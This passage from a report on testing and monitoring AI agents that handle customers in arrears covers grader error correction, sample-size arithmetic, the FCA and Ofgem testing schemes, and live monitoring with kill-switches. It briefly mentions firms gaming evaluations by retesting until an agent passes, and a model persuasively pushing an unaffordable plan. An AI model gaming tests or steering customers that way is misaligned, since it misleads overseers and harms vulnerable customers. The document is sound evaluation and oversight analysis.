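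Automated graders are fairly reliable on questions of fact but much less reliable on manner. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the automated fails in CXBench, but with only about 60% of a model's ratings of empathy and frustration at NatWest. A lender can reasonably use a model to check whether the agent mentioned a pause, but should have people judge whether the agent was kind.

Even a good grader distorts the result. Suppose an agent fails in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and the grader catches 80% of real failures but also wrongly fails 5% of good conversations. It will report 40 real failures and about 48 false ones, a failure rate of 8.8% when the truth is 5%. If experts mark a sample of the same conversations, including ones that the grader passed, the lender can estimate both of the grader's error rates and correct for them:

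true failure rate = (reported rate − false-fail rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-fail rate)

If a grader fails 8.75% of an agent's conversations, and is known to fail 80% of bad conversations and 5% of good ones, the agent's estimated failure rate is (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 5%. This correction works for common failures but not for rare ones. A grader that wrongly fails 5% of good conversations can't, by itself, establish whether an agent's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.5%, because its errors far outnumber the real failures. People then have to check every conversation the grader fails and a sample of those it passes.

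A grader built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same signs of vulnerability. If the model does not recognise "he always did the bills" as a sign of bereavement, it may miss the remark in both roles. Using a different company's model reduces the problem, though models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same signs. Telling the grader what is hidden in each scenario works better, because the grader then only has to decide whether the agent responded to it, which is much easier than noticing it unaided.

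### How many conversations are enough?

If an agent completes 300 test conversations without setting up an unaffordable plan, the lender can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it will never fail. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, after a test with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is three divided by the number of runs.

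By the same rule, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 failures in a million conversations. Whether this is acceptable depends on the failure. If a thousand customers were not told about a payment pause, the lender could put that right, at some cost. But it would be a catastrophe if a thousand people mentioned suicide and got no response, and no affordable number of test runs could show that the rate was low enough. To prevent failures this serious, the lender needs a barrier that does not depend on the agent's judgement, just as an energy supplier needs a block in the code that controls prepayment.

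The clean result also has to come from the first test. If the agent fails once in 300 runs, the lender would need 473 runs in total, with no further failure, to support the same 1% limit. With two failures, it would need 628. A team that fixes the fault and retests with the same scenarios may have fixed only those scenarios, so the new test should include ones the developers haven't seen. Repeating the whole test until the agent passes is worse. An agent that fails once in 500 conversations has a 55% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so two attempts would probably be enough to obtain an unwarranted certificate.

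The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conversations the agent will have. Thirty repeats of ten scenarios do not count as 300 independent runs, because an agent that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. A clean result on bereavement is also weak evidence about gambling. If the 300 runs cover ten kinds of vulnerability equally, each kind has only 30 runs, and 30 clean runs can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. To get that limit down to 1%, the lender needs 300 clean runs per kind, or 3,000 for each test in the table. Five tests would need 15,000 runs, which would take staff 2,500 hours to mark at ten minutes each. This explains the appeal of automated graders.

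Repeating a scenario tests whether customers in the same position get the same treatment. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes eight repeats in a row only 43% of the time if its failures are independent (0.9 to the power of eight). In practice, failures often cluster in particular cases, as they did in Guy's tests, and staff can then handle those cases. If the agent fails occasionally on every kind of case, the lender can't tell which ones to send to staff, so it has to improve the agent or add a check on its output.

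### The regulators' testing schemes

The FCA and Ofgem both help firms test AI, but none of their schemes certifies that an agent is fit to deal with vulnerable customers.

| Scheme | What a firm does there | Real customers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | Experiments with an early idea, using data and computing power from the FCA | No | Running |
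| FCA AI Live Testing | Tries out a finished system in the market, with support | Yes | Second group due to finish by the end of the year |
| Ofgem AI Reg Lab | Discusses a real or imagined use with experts | No | Running, with a summary after each session |
| Ofgem AI technical sandbox | Tests a system on representative data, away from live operations | No | Twelve-month pilot due to start in late autumn |
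| Ofgem Energy Regulation Sandbox | Runs live trials for which Ofgem may relax some rules | Yes | Running, and not limited to AI |

The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still exploring and experimenting, with FCA support. A lender could use it to find out whether a model can follow a conversation about arrears at all. AI Live Testing is for firms with a product ready for the market. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) requires applicants to show that they have already tested the system effectively and have plans for monitoring it, so the scheme does not replace the work described above. Each group of firms tests for about six months. The FCA can offer individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule where appropriate, but the scheme does not include auditing or certification.

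The proposal uses the example of a model that decides on loans. It suggests limiting the number of loans during the test, having humans approve decisions, setting a clear "stop button" procedure, and comparing approval rates and loan terms between groups of customers. All of these would also apply to arrears, with failed repayment plans in place of refused loans.

Firms have taken fifteen places in the FCA's AI testing initiative so far (FCA, 2026). The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the lender Gain Credit. The second, which started in April 2026, includes Barclays, Experian, UBS and the payments company GoCardless. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds, is in both. Advai, a London company specialising in AI testing, provides technical help. Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* (2025) lists debt resolution and complaint handling among the first group's projects,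 so that group is more relevant to customers in arrears. The second group's projects include payments made by agents and explanations of credit scores.

The FCA first proposed to publish an evaluation in spring 2026 and now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, firms that did not take part can learn from the FCA's October 2026 examples, which drew partly on both schemes. The evaluation would be most useful if it included measured failure rates and the tests that produced them. Respondents to the 2025 proposal said it was critical to evaluate AI meant to identify and support vulnerable customers, and a few wanted the scheme to develop ways of measuring whether a language model gives such customers wrong guidance or takes the wrong action.

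Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, presents the scheme partly as a cure for "POC paralysis", in which a proof of concept works but the firm never dares to launch it. This problem is real, and in some cases it deprives customers of a better service. But because the scheme exists to get products launched, those running it could find it awkward to report that a product should have stayed in the laboratory. The evaluation should therefore include how many firms stopped or withdrew, and why.

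Ofgem's closest work on vulnerable customers has been a discussion rather than a test. *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025) describes a session on a hypothetical chatbot that would analyse the sentiment of messages to identify vulnerable consumers and pass them to staff. Participants worried that the software would misclassify people and shut out those who struggle with digital services. They wanted audit trails and a "kill-switch". Because the session had no working chatbot to examine, it produced a list of risks but no measurements. Ofgem published the participants' views without adopting them.

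According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), participants in a later session on infrastructure investment, held in July 2026, agreed that AI should support such decisions and not make them. An energy supplier should be careful about applying this to arrears. A committee can study each of the few large investments a company makes, but it could not easily do the same for thousands of payment plans.

The technical sandbox should supply some of the missing measurements. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) sets out a pilot in which firms will test AI on representative data against agreed criteria, without affecting real consumers. Most of the 32 respondents wanted realistic tests that cover whole processes, not just models, and use synthetic data for rare cases. Testing whole processes matters for agents because their worst failures may occur between the model and the billing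 system. Energy UK (2026), the suppliers' trade body, agreed that Ofgem was right to consider how to limit direct harm to customers. Ofgem expects to publish the lessons by the end of 2027. The pilot may be running late, since Ofgem's web page *Artificial intelligence* still describes the sandbox as under consideration.

Ofgem has also begun to ask what evidence a supplier should have. Its call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), which closed in August, defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets the relevant criteria. Ofgem lists possible methods, including stress tests, attempts to make the system misbehave, independent audits and monitoring in use, and asks how they could support the fair treatment of vulnerable groups. It notes that the sector has no shared understanding of what counts as sufficient evidence. If the responses make a strong enough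 case, Ofgem will consult in early 2027 on guidance that would add no new requirements.

Frontier Economics advised Ofgem against setting universal error rates. That is right for most uses, because a supplier's tariff adviser and its arrears agent should not have to meet the same error rate. But the argument is weaker for the few failures that every supplier would agree are serious, such as ignoring a customer who depends on medical equipment. The regulators could write a common set of test conversations for these failures, keep some of them secret so that nobody can train an agent to pass them, and publish how each firm's agent performs. This would cost little compared with the savings that firms expect, and small suppliers would not have to write their own tests.

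### What only live monitoring can show

A pre-launch simulation ends with the conversation, so it cannot establish whether the customer later kept up the payments by skipping meals, borrowed elsewhere, or stopped opening the lender's messages. Even a six-month live trial would have been too short to measure the lasting difference in repayment that Choi and colleagues found. The lender's outcome testing therefore has to link each conversation to what happened to the customer afterwards.

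To judge those results, the lender can compare them with those of a random share of customers sent to staff, even after the launch, as long as anyone can switch. Small groups of customers still take a long time to assess. Suppose 20% of plans agreed with staff fail within six months, and the lender wants an 80% chance of noticing if the figure for the agent is 25%. It needs about 1,100 customers dealing with the agent and another 1,100 dealing with staff. If it sets up 20,000 plans a year and 5% are for recently bereaved customers, it has only 1,000 such customers a year to divide between the two, so the answer will take more than two years. Regulators could get it sooner by combining figures from several firms. Frontier Economics notes that a fault affecting a few of one supplier's customers may look trivial until it appears at every supplier that uses the same model.

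The agent may have changed since it was tested. The test results apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools, and a new version of any of these makes them partly out of date. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers continuously update some large models without users being able to see the changes. A lender should insist on a fixed version in its contract and repeat all the tests before accepting a new one. It should do this even if the new version is more capable in general, because a more capable model may also be more persuasive in presenting the £40 plan.

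The lender can watch for unannounced changes by running the same 300 scripted conversations every night. If the agent normally fails about nine of them, chance alone would produce 18 or more failures roughly once in 200 nights, so the lender should investigate such a result immediately. Customers also change. After a sharp rise in energy prices, the people in arrears will include many who have never missed a bill before, and they may describe their difficulties in ways that the old test conversations don't cover. Engineers call this data drift, and the lender can address it by continuing to add real conversations, with personal details removed, to the test set.

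Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so staff should read the conversations most likely to contain them. These include every conversation that led to a plan that failed within three months, every one in which the customer asked twice for a person, and every one in which the agent did not record a vulnerability that a later call revealed. Staff should also read a small random sample, because a customer whom the agent misunderstood may never miss a payment or complain. The lender could also telephone a few hundred customers a month after their plans begin and ask whether they are managing. Some will say yes out of embarrassment, but others will mention something they did not tell the agent.

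Monitoring protects customers only if it leads to action. Frontier Economics suggests deciding at the outset what will trigger a fresh review, such as a model update, wider permissions for the agent, worse outcomes for one group, or a failure at another firm using the same provider. It also separates whether the original decision to launch was reasonable from what the firm owes a customer who has had a poor outcome. A lender may have tested its agent well and still owe a customer a refund and a new plan.

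Lenders should rehearse switching the agent off, because some findings will be serious enough to require it. Respondents to the FCA wanted firms to include AI failures in their business continuity plans. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a week and the lender has kept only enough collectors for 300, switching it off would leave most customers with nobody to talk to, and managers would be reluctant to do it even with good evidence of harm. The number of trained staff in reserve therefore limits how quickly a lender can act on what its monitoring finds.
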